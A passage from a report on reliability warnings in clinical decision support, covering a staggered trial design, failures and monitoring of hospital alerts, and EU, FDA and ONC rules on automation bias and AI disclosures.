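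| Group | Months 1–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never warned | Advice only | Advice only |
| Always warned | Advice and warning | Advice and warning |
| Late start | Advice only | Advice and warning |
| Early stop | Advice and warning | Advice only |

For the first nine months, the trial compares 20 departments that have the warning with 20 that don't. In month 10, researchers estimate the immediate effect from the late-start group and the skilling effect from the early-stop group. The detector runs silently wherever the warning is off, so researchers know which cases it would have flagged and can compare the same kind of case in every group.

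The researchers add no errors. If each department receives 2,000 suggestions a month and 5% are wrong, the detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones, which gives each group 800 flagged errors in month 10. If doctors without the warning follow 40% of these wrong suggestions, detecting a fall to 30% would normally take about 350 cases per group, and perhaps twice as many because doctors in the same department tend to behave alike. The trial is large enough for that. But if doctors used to the warning followed 35% and doctors new to it followed 30%, confirming the difference would take about 2,700 cases per group, slightly more than the last three months combined would provide.

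The trial's two main outcomes should be how often doctors follow wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones. In every 1,000 suggestions, the detector flags 40 wrong ones. If the warning cut the share of these that doctors follow from 40% to 30%, it would prevent four errors. But if it also made doctors reject four more correct suggestions, the total number of mistakes would not change.

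Researchers could also measure other outcomes that would help explain the result, such as errors in unflagged cases, time per patient, repeat X-rays, calls to radiologists, treatment delays and return visits. They could track the share of appropriate responses, which Ray and colleagues proposed as a measure of fatigue, and interview doctors in the first, ninth and last months. The trial could not show whether the program is worth having, since every group receives its advice. Testing that would require a fifth group that works without the program.

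### When alerts break

An alert that passes its trial can stop working later. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright and colleagues, 2016) describes such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. A reminder to test children for lead stopped after an accidental edit to its rule.

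Alerts at the same hospital also began to fire when they should not have. An upgrade to the record software set off many spurious alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification system caused alerts to recommend aspirin or similar drugs for patients who already took one. In the researchers' preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, 93% of respondents had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Those who had seen one may have been more likely to respond.

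Clinicians notice false alerts, but they cannot tell an alert that has stopped working from a run of patients without the problem. Hospitals can detect stopped alerts by counting how often each rule fires. A rule that normally fires 20 times a day has almost certainly failed if it does not fire for a whole day. A working rule that fires once a week on average has about a 5% chance of not firing for three weeks, so counting would take weeks to reveal a fault. For rare alerts, staff can instead keep fictional patients in a test copy of the system, some who should trigger the alert and some who should not, and test the alert on them every night and after every update.

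Alert counts can also reveal partial failures. If new prescriptions use a new drug code while old ones keep the previous code, an alert that recognizes only the old code will fire less and less often over months. Staff could notice this sooner by tracking the number of alerts per patient taking the drug.

A broken reliability warning is especially dangerous because clinicians may be reassured when no warning appears. If the detector loses access to the laboratory results it checks, the screen should show that the check isn't running. A hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch off a faulty alert at any hour, and a record of every change to the rules, the model and the systems that supply their data.

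Staff need to keep reviewing cases to learn whether the warning still finds errors and whether clinicians still respond to it, because drift detection can only detect changes in the inputs. They could review a small random sample of flagged and unflagged cases each month, as they did during the silent run. Of the 106 published trials in Chen and colleagues' review, only three reported ongoing monitoring of the software's performance, and only four described the results of any performance errors.

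### European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

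These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how a developer should keep users aware of automation bias. It doesn't require a reliability warning, a limit on false warnings or a trial with clinicians. A developer might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual or a training course, although errors still affected the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. The article also doesn't mention alert fatigue, so a system could satisfy its wording with messages that clinicians soon learn to close.

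Many ordinary alerts will probably fall outside the Act, because its explanatory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Most drug interaction and dose alerts work this way. Medical device law may still apply to them.

### US device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is excluded. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one is that it must not analyze medical images or certain signals, so programs that interpret X-rays or ECGs generally remain devices.

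The fourth criterion has the most bearing on warnings. Clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Under the January 2026 guidance, urgency is a reason to doubt that they can. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* connects this to the FDA's concern that automation bias is more likely when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define a time-critical decision. It is therefore unclear how the FDA would treat an alert that gives a doctor, say, four hours to act.

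The guidance also comes close to recommending reliability warnings. According to the CITI Program's summary, the FDA expects the software's output to include context such as missing or unusual inputs. A message that the last creatinine result is eight months old would fit. However, FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this expectation covers what the screen displays, not whether clinicians notice it or make better decisions as a result.

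The fourth criterion also assumes that clinicians who can check the reasons for a recommendation will do so and judge them well. The experiments with explanations and citations only weakly support this assumption. Software could therefore avoid review as a device because it displays its reasons, even if nobody has tested whether clinicians use them to catch its errors.

### US rules for health records

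A separate set of rules covers decision support in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for record software, and hospitals need certified software to receive certain Medicare payments. A rule finalized in late 2023 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts about how they had built, validated and maintained each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). These facts include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope and descriptions of its training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers could provide the information through a link, so clinicians did not have to see it when they made a decision.

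The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. They describe the tool in general and don't warn that its advice may be wrong for a particular patient. But they could help a hospital create such a warning. If a disclosure showed that developers had trained a model only on adults, the hospital could block the model's output for children or attach a warning to it.

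In October 2026, ONC published a new rule that withdraws all of these disclosure requirements from December 28, 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers also no longer have to submit plans for testing their certified products in real-world use.

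Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. That may be a fair criticism of the disclosures as an aid to doctors at the bedside, who may never open the link, but it is less persuasive for the hospital staff who choose the software and decide which patients it should cover. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

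National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. For a hospital that wants to test and monitor a warning, the contract now matters most. It could require the developer to describe the training data, provide a silent mode, log every input and flag with a timestamp, and give notice before changing the model. A large hospital group may be able to insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital probably has less bargaining power and fewer staff to review the logs.
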